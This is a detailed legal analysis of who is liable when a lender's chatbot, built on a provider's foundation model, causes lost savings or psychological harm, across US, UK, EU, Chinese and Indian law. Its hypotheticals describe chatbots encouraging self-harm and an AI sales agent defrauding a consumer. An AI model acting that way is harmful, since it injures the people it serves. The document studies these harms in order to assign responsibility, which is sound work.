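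At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Republican senators warned that regulation could cause the United States to fall behind China, Roll Call reported. Hawley answered that AI systems are products and that people who make them recklessly should be responsible for the damage. Recklessness is a much harder standard for a victim to meet than strict liability, so his argument supports his own bill better than it supports strict liability. The law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, while praising the common law's ability to adapt. Under the AI LEAD Act, foreign developers would face the same claims as American ones when they sell in the United States, so the rule would not favour Chinese companies in that market. It could still leave American companies with less money to compete elsewhere.

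The AI LEAD Act has no size threshold, so its definition of a developer includes a student who writes a filter and gives it away. The EU directive, by contrast, exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. The model bill largely avoids this problem because it treats only the makers of the most capable models as manufacturers.

The AI LEAD Act would apply to any suit filed after its enactment, even if the harm happened earlier. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* notes that this raises concerns about fairness and due process. The concern is modest for physical and psychological injuries, since state law already allows many such claims. It is more serious for lost savings, because a lender that launched its chatbot in 2025 could face strict liability for a kind of loss that the law did not generally cover then. Congress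 could remove the objection by limiting the act to harm that occurs after its enactment.

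## Negligence: what reasonable care requires of each firm

The bills are still pending in Congress, but an injured customer can already sue either company for negligence. The customer must prove that the company owed a duty of care, that it breached that duty by failing to take reasonable care, and that the breach caused a kind of harm the company could have foreseen. A court judges each company on its own conduct, so it may find both, one, or neither liable for the same harmful answer.

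Many scholars of AI law prefer rules stricter than negligence, but *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) defends negligence as the main basis for claims against the developers of foundation models. Product liability covers products that a company sells or distributes, so it may not reach a developer that uses a dangerous model internally or lets thieves copy it. The duty to take reasonable care covers both. A court applying negligence can also consider a model's benefits to the wider public. A developer that had to pay for every accident while others enjoyed most of the benefits might withhold useful functions. These arguments matter less for the lender's chatbot, an ordinary commercial product, and the injured customer would still prefer not to have to prove carelessness.

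### Lost savings and psychological injury

American negligence law protects people broadly against physical injury, but protects them against economic loss and emotional injury only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan calls the result the "remedial black-hole problem" and gives the example of an AI sales agent that malfunctions because its developer was careless and defrauds a consumer, who has no negligence claim against anybody under existing doctrine. Both of the lender's customers may be in this position, since one lost only money and the other has a psychological injury, for which claims are much easier if it led to bodily harm.

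Ramakrishnan proposes that courts extend the duty to cover AI systems whose actions would be an intentional tort or a crime if a person had committed them. That would help a customer whom the chatbot deceived into a fraudulent investment, but not one who received the kind of wrong advice an honest adviser might give. A second proposal, a duty to meet clear safety expectations, might help the second customer too, but courts would have to decide how accurate the public expects a free chatbot to be.

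One existing exception, negligent misrepresentation, covers some careless false statements on which a person reasonably relies. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal applied it to a chatbot in a small-claims case. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. A page linked in the same reply said they could not, and Air Canada refused the refund.

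The tribunal held that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling a service to a consumer. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was only part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. It awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars, the difference between what Moffatt paid and the reduced fare.

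The customer who lost savings could make the same argument against the lender. The *Moffatt* decision carries little weight elsewhere, though. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The tribunal did not examine how Air Canada had tested the chatbot, Air Canada offered no information about the technology, and nobody asked whether a supplier shared the blame.

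English law would probably also treat the lender and the model provider differently. Bristows' *Can AI be sued* explains that liability for economic loss generally depends on a "special relationship" in which one party has assumed responsibility to the other. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by the judge Geoffrey Vos, published a non-binding statement of how existing law applies to AI, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the Taskforce expects courts to treat a chatbot's statements as a business's own if the business presents the chatbot as speaking with its authority. A business that clearly labels the answers as AI-generated and unreviewed is less likely to be liable. The developer of the underlying model is unlikely to count as making a statement to the customer,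 so a British customer who lost savings would normally have to sue the lender.

Negligence also matters more in Britain than in the EU because Britain's strict liability law for defective products, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, generally covers AI only as part of a physical product. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, plans to review this limit. Until Parliament changes the act, a customer with a psychological injury has to show that somebody was careless.

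### What the model provider should have foreseen

The outcome of a negligence case can depend on how broadly the court describes the harm. Abungu (2026) expects plaintiffs to describe the risk in general terms and defendants to focus on the specific error. A provider can easily foresee that a consumer chatbot will sometimes respond badly to a person in distress, but it can hardly foresee that its model will tell one borrower, after forty messages about a credit-card bill, to stop taking prescribed medication.

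In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu argues that excusing developers because the path to the harm was novel or obscure would misallocate responsibility. The UK Taskforce seems to agree. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* describes developers and deployers as highly likely to be liable for harm from AI acting autonomously "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The words "of the kind" favour describing the acts in general terms, but the description cannot be too general. If a court asked only whether AI might harm somebody, every harm would be foreseeable and the foreseeability test would not limit liability.

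The provider's best argument is that its model has thousands of uses. Whittaker, who advised on the UK statement, reports in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* that the Taskforce considers the developer of a narrowly targeted application likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. It considers the developer of a foundation model usually unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. That view helps the provider much less if the model encouraged self-harm, because people in distress write to every kind of consumer chatbot, and suits such as *Garcia* have publicized the danger.

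The Taskforce considers a developer unlikely to be liable for an outsider's deliberate misuse unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the developer had the power to prevent the misuse and should have used it. The more general the AI's purpose, the more extreme the circumstances must be for the developer to be liable. A&O Shearman doubts the Taskforce's comparison with a knife maker, because misuse of an AI model could do far more damage. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can also cut off a customer, which a knife maker cannot do after selling a knife. A provider that has published its model for download has about as little control over its use as the knife maker.

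In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights criticises the freedom of large developers to pass liability to the firms that deploy their systems, because those firms are often in a worse position to identify risks. The Taskforce was describing existing law, so this criticism is an argument for legislation and does not show that the Taskforce misread the cases.

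California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). It covers both the provider and the lender, and an argument like Air Canada's would probably fail under it. Defendants can still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. The lender may therefore blame the company that trained the model, and the provider may argue that nobody could have predicted the answer, though that will often sound much like the argument the statute prohibits.

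Rane (2026) argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that the foreseeability of harmful AI behaviour largely depends on how diligently the AI's creators look for it, and that they currently have little incentive to do so. Ramakrishnan adds that the prospect of lawsuits can further discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. A developer cannot plead ignorance if it skipped a test that a reasonable developer would have run, but the customer must then prove what the test would have found. Ramakrishnan therefore concludes that negligence law needs support from regulation that checks developers' safety work in advance.

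### When the provider can rely on the lender

Suppose the provider knows that its model tends to agree with users who describe their situation as hopeless. It has no contact with the lender's customers, so it can realistically warn only the lender. American courts handle such cases under the learned or informed intermediary doctrine, which developed mainly for prescription drugs. A drug manufacturer meets its duty to warn by giving adequate warnings to the doctor, who weighs the risk for each patient.

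Under a related rule, a supplier of goods such as industrial chemicals can rely on the buyer to warn the people who handle the goods, if that reliance is reasonable. Courts consider how dangerous the goods are, how likely the buyer is to pass on the warning, and how hard it would be for the supplier to reach the users directly. It is unsettled whether courts will apply either rule to a foundation model.

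The lender resembles the chemical buyer more than the doctor. Nobody at the lender considers each customer's circumstances before the chatbot answers, and the lender gains if customers keep using the chatbot. But only the lender controls the chat window, so the provider's reliance on the lender is reasonable in principle. A court should still look at what the provider told the lender and what the provider learned afterwards.

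Passing the warning on to customers would achieve little, because a notice that the chatbot may be too agreeable is of little use to somebody in a crisis. The provider needs the lender to act on the warning, for example by testing for excessive agreement and transferring distressed customers earlier. To prompt these steps, the warning needs to give the circumstances in which the problem occurs, with measured rates, rather than a vague statement that the model can make mistakes.

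Hacker and Holweg similarly argue that a model provider generally should not be responsible for risks that arise solely from how a customer applies the model, unless, for example, it failed to give adequate instructions or warnings about known limitations. The provider should also no longer be entitled to rely on the lender once it learns that the lender is ignoring the warning. If the provider's abuse monitoring repeatedly flags conversations about self-harm in the lender's account, the provider can no longer assume that the lender has the problem under control. A provider whose model runs on a cloud host may never see those conversations, so it has less reason to doubt the lender.

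### What the lender has to test and monitor

Reasonable care depends on what customers use the chatbot for, which the lender knows. Hacker and Holweg recommend that the provider test the base model on standard benchmarks, and that the customising firm then test the adapted model in its own setting with measures suited to it. A lender that relies only on the provider's published results has not tested its own system prompt or filter, or how the chatbot responds to the way its customers write.

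Hacker and Holweg also borrow an engineering method called failure mode and effects analysis, in which a firm lists the ways its product can fail and ranks them by severity, frequency and how hard they are to detect. A missed message about suicide would rank high even if it were rare, because the harm is grave and missed messages cannot appear in the filter's reports. The lender has to look for such messages another way, for example by having staff read a random sample of the conversations the filter passed.

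American judges sometimes treat a company as careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose 200 customers a year write to the chatbot in a crisis, one in 100 of them suffers a serious injury because of its answer, and the average loss is $200,000. The expected loss is $400,000 a year. If on-call staff would cost $60,000 a year and prevent half of these injuries, they would prevent $200,000 of harm, so the lender would be careless not to have them. If they would prevent only a tenth of the injuries, or $40,000 of harm, the lender would not be careless under this test. Courts rarely have such exact figures, and the cost of a precaution must include its side effects, such as the harmless questions that a strict filter blocks.

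The UK Taskforce gives professionals more concrete guidance. A&O Shearman's summary lists failures that are likely to be careless, including using an untested provider's system without proper checks and not supervising its output. A mortgage adviser who passes on the chatbot's answers would clearly have to meet this standard. Courts may expect similar care from a lender that uses no human adviser, and may treat financial regulators' standards as further evidence of what reasonable care requires.

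Some bodies, such as hospitals, owe "non-delegable" duties. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that a hospital can be liable for harm from an AI tool even if it was not negligent in allowing the tool's use. An ordinary lender probably owes its customers no such duty. If a flaw in the model injures a customer, a lender that took reasonable care in choosing, testing and supervising the chatbot can therefore defeat a negligence claim, though it would be liable under the EU's strict liability rules.

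A lender's position worsens once it knows about a failure. In *Moffatt*, an Air Canada representative admitted in February 2023 that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. If the chatbot had kept giving the same answer, the next misled customer would have had a much stronger case. The same reasoning applies to a lender whose staff have reported missed crisis messages. The lender must at least investigate and, if the fault is serious, restrict the chatbot until the fault is fixed.

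A customer rarely knows any of this when the case begins. Ramakrishnan proposes that clear misbehaviour by a model, such as encouraging a child to commit suicide, should let a jury find carelessness without other evidence. Courts already allow similar inferences from some accidents. Under a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. The proposal would make it cheaper to bring a case against the provider when the model itself produced the dangerous text. It would be harder to apply to a filter, because filters are known to miss some messages, so a single miss is not clearly a malfunction.

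### Does adding a guardrail increase the lender's exposure?

A cautious lawyer might advise the lender not to install a distress filter. The argument for this advice relies on section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which concerns people who undertake to protect others. Georgia, California, Kansas and Delaware, among other states, have adopted it. Advocate Magazine's *Absent a special relationship between plaintiff and defendant* lists the elements that California courts apply. For the lender, they would be as follows.

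1. The lender undertook to provide a protective service when it installed the filter.
2. It should have recognised that customers in distress needed this protection.
3. It was careless, for example because it never tested the filter on messages like those its customers send.
4. A customer suffered physical harm as a result.
5. The carelessness increased the risk, or the lender had taken over a duty that another company owed the customer, or somebody relied on the filter.

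If all five are true, the lender is liable for its poor filter. The next assumption in the argument is that a lender without a filter would have undertaken nothing and so would owe nothing.

The first premise requires more than switching on software. Kansas courts require that the defendant "did more than act" and either assumed an obligation or intended to benefit somebody. A lender that advertises round-the-clock monitoring for customers in crisis has clearly done so. Section 324A also concerns services rendered to one party for the protection of another, so it fits a software company that builds the lender's filter better than it fits the lender. For a firm that undertakes to protect its own customers, the matching rule is section 323, which the Kansas courts applied in similar terms in *Cunningham v. Braum's Ice Cream*. Section 324A does cover the lender if it promised the model provider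 that it would install safeguards.

The fourth premise excludes many of the lender's customers. Justice Ecker of Connecticut's Supreme Court describes the section as covering foreseeable physical harm to people outside a contract. Lost savings do not qualify, and psychological injury without bodily harm probably does not either.

The fifth premise is the hardest to establish. Many courts compare the risk with what it would have been if the defendant had done nothing. A filter that stops 69 of 100 harmful answers leaves customers safer than no filter, so under that comparison the 31 it misses do not increase the risk. Failure B does increase it, because a filter that deletes a correct warning leaves the customer worse off than having no filter.

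Reliance is a more likely basis. A customer who has never heard of the filter cannot rely on it, but section 324A also counts reliance by the party that received the service. The Georgia Supreme Court adopted the section in *Huggins v. Aetna Casualty & Surety Company* (1980), after a lower court had held in an earlier case against an insurer that an employer's reliance could be enough. By analogy, the customer could sue a filter vendor if the lender had dismissed its human reviewers because it trusted the filter. The customer could also sue the lender if the provider had relaxed a built-in safeguard because the lender promised to replace it.

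The argument's final assumption is wrong for a lender that offers its own chatbot, because the lender created the danger and so owes its customers reasonable care with or without a filter. Section 324A matters most for outsiders who would otherwise owe the customer no duty of care. A California Court of Appeal considered the section in a case where workers' safety depended partly on a consultant their employer had hired. The software house is in much the same position, because it designs controls for people who are not its clients.

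Omitting a precaution that similar firms normally take is evidence of carelessness. If most lenders filter questions about self-harm and transfer those customers to staff, a jury can reasonably ask why one lender did not. Following industry custom helps a defendant but does not guarantee that it will win. In 1932 an American appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, even though the industry had not generally adopted radios.

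Two Chinese decisions show how courts can treat controls as part of reasonable care. King & Wood Mallesons' *China's First Case on AIGC Output Infringement* reports that on 8 February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court found that the operator of an AI image site had infringed the copyright in Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. JD Supra reports that the site used another company's model through a software connection. Wolters Kluwer's *"Awaken, the warrior of light"* explains that the court rejected the operator's argument that this company was ultimately responsible.

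The court considered that the site should have warned users, provided a complaints channel and labelled its images. Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement* reports that the court ordered the site to add controls such as keyword filters. The court did not order the removal of Ultraman pictures from the training data, because the site had not trained the model. The model's supplier was not a defendant, so the court did not decide its liability. The site had to pay 10,000 yuan (about $1,400). The case is only a loose guide to a claim for injury, because it concerned copyright and the duties came largely from Chinese rules on generative AI, but it shows a court requiring guardrails from the downstream firm without ordering changes to the model.

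The Hangzhou Internet Court reached the opposite result in December 2025 for a company that ran a general chatbot on its own model. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) reports that the company was not liable for a false answer. It had used common industry measures to improve accuracy and reminded users that answers might be wrong. A lender that omitted such measures could not have used this defence. Following common industry measures might still not be enough where the danger is suicide, since a general reminder about accuracy offers little protection.

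The UK Taskforce's view of software updates raises the same concern about discouraging safety work. The Taskforce suggests that an application developer that has issued updates to address risks may be more likely to have assumed a duty of care. A&O Shearman finds this surprising, because it seems to punish a firm for helping. But not updating is also risky, since a customer may be harmed and a court may find a duty anyway. The lender should therefore install the filter and be careful about what it promises. It should also expect the filter's records to reveal failures, which it must then address.

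### Replaying the failure

A careless company is liable only if its carelessness caused the harm. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened without the breach. For a chatbot, an investigator can partly answer this by replaying the conversation. Hacker and Holweg propose keeping a base version of the model, which would let the investigator compare its responses with those of the modified model. According to A&O Shearman, the UK Taskforce also accepts that simulations with different inputs or guardrails may help to prove causation.

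The investigator needs the conversation up to the harmful answer, the exact model version and its settings, the system prompt, any documents the chatbot retrieved, and the filter with its threshold. The investigator runs the base model on the same message many times without the lender's controls and counts the harmful answers, then repeats the test with the system prompt and filter added. Finally, the investigator replaces each layer with the version a careful company would have used, because the legal question is whether a careful choice would have prevented the harm, and removing the filter shows only whether it helps.

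The figures below are invented. For Failure A, they represent 1,000 reruns of the message that led to the harmful answer. For Failure C, they represent one answer to each of 1,000 different test messages, because the question is how well the filter works with the new model in general.

| Failure | Set-up | Harmful drafts | Stopped by the filter | Reach the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Base model alone | 40 | No filter | 40 |
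| A | Same model with the lender's prompt and filter | 40 | 28 | 12 |
| A | Same model and prompt, stronger filter | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| A | Safer comparable model, lender's prompt and filter | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| C | Old model, lender's filter | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| C | New model, lender's filter | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| C | New model, retuned filter | 10 | 8 | 2 |

#### Failure A: the filter misses harmful text

The base model writes the harmful text as often without the lender's system prompt as with it, so the prompt did not cause it. A safer model would have produced 4 harmful drafts instead of 40. If a careful provider would have achieved that rate, about 36 of the 40 drafts would not have existed, so there is about a 90% chance that the provider's carelessness caused this draft. In a civil case, the customer only needs to show that this is more likely than not. If a careful provider's model would still have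 written 25 harmful drafts, the chance falls to 37.5% and the claim against the provider fails on this evidence.

The investigator can test the filter more directly because a classifier, unlike the main model, normally gives the same result for the same text. The investigator can run the logged draft through the stronger filter and see whether the filter blocks it. If it does, the customer must still show that a careful lender would have chosen that filter. The lender can reply that the stronger filter blocks too many harmless questions.

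Both companies can be liable in Failure A because the customer would have been safe if either had done its job. The provider may argue that the lender's poor filter broke the chain of causation. American courts usually reject this argument if the later carelessness was foreseeable, and a provider that knows filters' published error rates can easily foresee a miss. The replay results can help a jury compare the two companies' fault, which AB 316 expressly allows in California.

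#### Failure C: an update defeats the filter

Both versions of the model write 10 harmful drafts, so on this measure the update did not make the model more dangerous. But the old filter now stops 3 of them instead of 7, a problem that appears only when the model and filter are run together.

The remaining question is who should have run the tests. If the provider announced the update a month ahead and the lender switched without retesting, the lender was probably careless. If the provider changed the model without notice and the harm occurred the next day, the lender may have done nothing wrong. If the harm occurred three months later, regular testing should have revealed the drop in the filter's performance by then, so the lender is probably liable even if nobody told it about the update. The provider could also have breached its duty of care by failing to give notice, if it knew that customers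 tuned filters to the old version's phrasing.

An investigator who tunes a replacement filter on the answer that caused the injury can easily make the lender look worse than it was. The investigator should tune the filter only on data that the lender had, or should have had, before the accident.

#### What defeats the test

A model's answers vary between runs, so a failure may not recur in the replay. If a model writes a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, there is about a 37% chance that 1,000 reruns will produce none. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 reruns. A clean replay of ten or twenty runs therefore provides almost no evidence about a rare failure. Replays can estimate how often the model fails, but only a log of the original draft can prove what it wrote on the day.

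The provider may also have retired the model version. The lender can keep a copy of a downloadable model, but it cannot rerun a hosted model that the provider has retired. It would learn little about the original by testing the successor, as Failure C shows. The provider may be the only company with a stored copy, and it has little reason to offer to run a test that could show its model at fault.

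Missing logs cause more basic problems, because an investigator needs the logged draft to tell Failure A from Failure B and the logged settings to reconstruct the layer. A&O Shearman notes that English courts can draw inferences against a defendant whose failure to keep records contributed to the uncertainty. The tribunal in *Moffatt* drew an inference against Air Canada when the airline offered no evidence of the fare it would have charged. The EU's presumptions of defect can have a similar effect under strict liability.

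The replay can also be misleading when a failure needs both layers. Suppose the lender's prompt tells the chatbot to discuss only budgeting, and the model follows instructions so closely that it answers a message about suicide with savings tips. Without the prompt, the same model offers a crisis line, and a different model offers one even with the prompt. Changing either layer prevents the failure, so an investigator who tries only one change will blame that layer. Because both layers were necessary, the court must return to the question of breach. The answer usually counts against the lender, because it wrote the prompt and was able to test the combination before launch.

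English law also has a rule for cases where several breaches combine and none was necessary or sufficient alone. According to Mishcon de Reya, it may be enough that a company's breach "materially contributed to the damage", and the Taskforce sees no reason in principle why this could not apply to AI. A lender's careless prompt, a vendor's weak filter and a provider's poor warning could each meet this test, but the customer would have to prove that each company was careless and that its breach contributed to the same injury.

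## Financial-conduct rules and the regulated firm's responsibility

The laws described so far do little for the customer who lost savings, because strict liability mostly excludes pure economic loss and negligence covers it only in narrow circumstances. But a lender is usually a regulated firm, and its regulators enforce conduct rules that do cover lost money. These rules differ between countries but share a principle about outsourcing. A regulated firm may pay another company to carry out a function, but it stays responsible to its regulator for the result, so a bank that hires a call centre is responsible for what the call centre tells customers.

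The regulator licenses the bank and can inspect it, fine it or withdraw its licence, but it usually has no such power over the call centre. If responsibility moved with outsourced work, a bank could use a contract to escape supervision.

Renting a foundation model may not count as outsourcing, since the model provider sells the same service to everybody and takes over no function from the lender. Whether it counts affects which contract terms the lender needs, but has little effect on the lender's responsibility for its chatbot, because conduct rules cover whatever the lender tells its customers.

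### United Kingdom

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how British financial firms treat their customers, does not intend to write rules specific to AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists the existing rules that regulators apply instead, including the Consumer Duty, the outsourcing rules and the regime for senior managers.

The Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. A firm must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and support customers in pursuing their financial objectives. It must also monitor the outcomes its customers get, with particular attention to vulnerable people, many of whom are in debt. The lender therefore cannot comply merely by buying a well-regarded model. However, the duty does not impose strict liability. If the lender tested the chatbot on realistic questions and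 corrected faults quickly, one wrong answer would give the FCA little reason to fine it.

Under Chapter 8 of the FCA's rules on systems and controls, a firm that outsources a critical or important function remains fully responsible for its regulatory obligations. It must check that the supplier is competent, supervise the work, keep access to the relevant data, and be able to end the arrangement without harming customers. These rules apply in full to banks and investment firms and less strictly to some other firms.

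Firms find this supervision difficult when they cannot inspect the supplier's model. MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026) reports that the FCA spoke to around 140 firms during 2025 and called it a "challenge" for them to judge whether a supplier's AI fits their own risk frameworks. The law firm WilmerHale, in *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), sees a risk of enforcement when a firm cannot produce evidence that it tested, validated or oversaw a third party's model. Ropes & Gray (2026) similarly advises firms to be able to show how their AI governance works in practice.

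Good evidence for the lender's safety layer would probably be the same test results, settings history and sampled conversations that would help the lender defend a negligence claim. A policy document stating that the chatbot has a filter would be much weaker evidence.

#### What the FCA added in 2026

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded that the financial regulators were not doing enough to manage the risks of AI. According to Addleshaw Goddard, it asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much assurance senior managers need when AI could harm customers.

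The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, gives examples of good and poor practice from its supervision and testing programmes. In LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins sorts the guidance into three areas: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The firm expects closer scrutiny and advises companies to compare each of their AI uses with the FCA's examples. The FCA also warned of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*). Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* expect enforcement over failings that the FCA found at more than 200 companies.

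#### Personal accountability

Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager of a financial firm has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the FCA can fine that manager personally, provided it proves that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The Treasury Committee's report quotes the FCA's David Geale, who said that individuals in financial firms are "on the hook" for harm that AI causes to consumers. Aveni, which sells AI to financial firms, complained in its June blog post *AI agents and the SMCR* (2026) that the FCA had not yet explained what this responsibility requires.

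The complaint continued after the October guidance. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argues in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the guidance does little to clarify what the regulator expects. The general test still gives some direction. A manager who approved the filter without seeing its error rate would struggle to show that they took reasonable steps. One who asked for tests, read the results and set a date for the next round would have a good defence, even though nobody at the lender could inspect the foundation model's internal workings.

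#### Compensation

The Consumer Duty does not give customers a right to sue, but private individuals can sue for losses caused by breaches of many other FCA rules, such as those on investment advice, under section 138D of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. Most customers will find it easier to complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for them. An ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances and can order the firm to pay up to a limit of more than £400,000. If the customer accepts the decision, it binds the firm.

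The service covers regulated lending and connected activities, including advice, so the lender's chatbot probably falls within its remit. The model provider falls outside it unless it is a regulated firm. If many customers have lost money in the same way, the FCA can also require the firm to compensate all of them.

### European Union

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, sets out how financial firms must manage their technology and its suppliers. Under Article 28, a firm that uses outside technology services remains fully responsible for complying with DORA and other financial services law. The act covers banks, insurers, investment firms and payment companies, among others. A consumer lender that isn't licensed as one of these types of firm may not be covered.

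Article 30 requires every contract with a technology supplier to describe the service, state where the supplier processes data, set service levels, and oblige the supplier to help with incidents and cooperate with supervisors. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also include rights of access, inspection and audit, and an exit plan. The supplier must also report developments that could materially affect its ability to meet the agreed service levels.

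Whether this last duty protects against Failure C, in which a model update makes the old filter ineffective, depends on the service levels the parties agreed. If those cover only uptime and response speed, the supplier can change the model's phrasing without reporting anything. It is also doubtful whether a money-help chatbot supports a critical function, because the test is whether a disruption would materially damage the firm's finances, services or compliance, and a bank could operate for weeks without a budgeting assistant.

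DORA mainly aims to keep systems secure and running. It requires firms to keep a register of technology contracts, record incidents, and test how systems cope with failures and attacks. A filter can let through bad advice without causing an outage or a security breach. National supervisors can sanction a bank that breaches DORA, but the act gives the bank's customers no right to compensation.

Other EU rules cover the advice itself. A firm that recommends investments must assess whether they suit the customer. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) stated in May 2024 that a firm's management body remains responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them. Compensation depends on national law and each country's complaints body, so a customer may have access to a free ombudsman in one member state but have to go to court in another.

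### United States

#### Banks

American banks checked their models under SR 11-7, a 2011 letter, until 17 April 2026, when the three federal banking agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the agencies also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models.

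The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies leave each bank to decide on controls for them through its general risk management. The guidance therefore covers a bank's statistical credit score but not its money-help chatbot. Whether it covers the filter depends on the type of filter. The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates, so a conventional classifier that gives each message a probability of harm seems to qualify. A filter that is itself a language model, such as Llama Guard, probably doesn't.

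Even so, the guidance offers a sensible method for checking a model whose maker withholds the code and training data. The agencies accept that a vendor may never share these, but they still expect the bank to understand the product's design, development data and performance. The bank should compare the product's output with real results, keep monitoring it, and document and justify any changes it makes to suit its own business. If the bank cannot evaluate the model's theory, it can use interpretability measures or compare the model with others. A bank could apply this method to a chatbot by scoring its answers against those of qualified staff and running a rival model on the same questions.

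The agencies include interactions and dependencies between models in aggregate risk, which matters for the safety layer because Failure C arises from them. They also recommend validating a model before its first use. If the bank cannot wait for validation, they recommend limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

The guidance is not binding. Supervisors will not criticise a bank solely for departing from it, but they can still act on violations of law or on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. The accounting firm KPMG notes that the agencies plan to ask for information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones, so more guidance may follow.

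In June 2023 the same agencies issued separate guidance on third-party relationships. Under this guidance, using a supplier does not reduce a bank's duty to operate safely and comply with the law, including consumer protection law. The agencies expect a bank to investigate a supplier before signing a contract, monitor it afterwards and plan for the end of the relationship. The bank has to do more checking when the supplier performs a critical activity.

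A bank customer who lost savings cannot sue under the federal ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices in consumer finance. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the banking agencies can order restitution, but they choose which cases to bring. Many states have laws against deceptive practices that let consumers sue. These claims work best if the chatbot made a false statement about the bank's own product, such as a savings account with a hidden exit fee.

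#### Brokers

In Regulatory Notice 24-09, issued in June 2024, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's own regulator for American brokers, reminded firms that its rules apply whatever technology they use, and whether they build an AI tool or buy it. A broker must supervise its chatbot as it supervises its other business, and the chatbot's messages must be fair and balanced, as a human employee's must be.

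FINRA's annual oversight report of December 2025 gave examples of useful records, including logs of prompts and outputs, a note of which model version the firm used and when, and regular human checks of the output for errors and bias. A broker with these records could show within hours that its filter had begun to fail on the day of an update. FINRA can fine or expel member firms and their staff and order them to repay customers. Customers can also bring claims in FINRA arbitration, which member firms cannot refuse. FINRA has no authority over a model provider that is not a member.

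### India and Hong Kong

India has the most direct rule of these countries. In February 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), which regulates the securities markets, added regulation 16C to its rules for intermediaries. The *Securities and Exchange Board of India (Intermediaries) (Amendment) Regulations, 2025* (2025) makes any firm that SEBI regulates "solely responsible" for its use of AI, whatever the scale of that use and whether the firm designed the tool or bought it from a third party. The responsibility covers the security and integrity of investors' data, the output the firm relies on, and compliance with the law.

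SEBI's *Assigning responsibility for the use of artificial intelligence tools*, the memorandum that asked its board to approve the rule, explains the reasons for it. Brokers, exchanges and mutual funds had been reporting their use of AI since 2019, and their reports showed that it had spread to order execution and customer service, including chatbots. SEBI expected that assigning responsibility would bring "more seriousness" to firms' use of these tools and protect investors.

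The memorandum supports a narrow reading of "solely", since its purpose is to place responsibility on the persons SEBI regulates. A broker cannot avoid responsibility to SEBI by blaming its vendor, but the rule does not expressly cancel any claim that an investor or the broker may have against the vendor under general law. A court could still read the word more widely, to mean that a model provider has no liability to anybody. SEBI could have made this clearer by writing "responsible to the Board".

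Regulation 16C also does not specify what a firm must check. SEBI proposed answers in a June 2025 consultation paper, *Guidelines for Responsible Usage of AI/ML in Indian Securities Markets*. According to ICSI, the professional body for Indian company secretaries, the proposals would bar senior managers from delegating their accountability and require firms to oversee their vendors and tell clients in plain language where AI affects them directly. SEBI had not issued the final version by mid-November 2026, when its chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, promised detailed guidelines soon. They will include mandatory disclosures and human supervision of critical decisions, according to IANS's *SEBI to issue AI usage guidelines for capital markets* (2026).

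SEBI can take enforcement action against a firm that breaches regulation 16C, as TaxGuru notes, but the rule does not itself entitle the investor to compensation. In November, Business Today's *SEBI's AI rules* (2026) still raised the question of who pays when an algorithm gives wrong investment advice.

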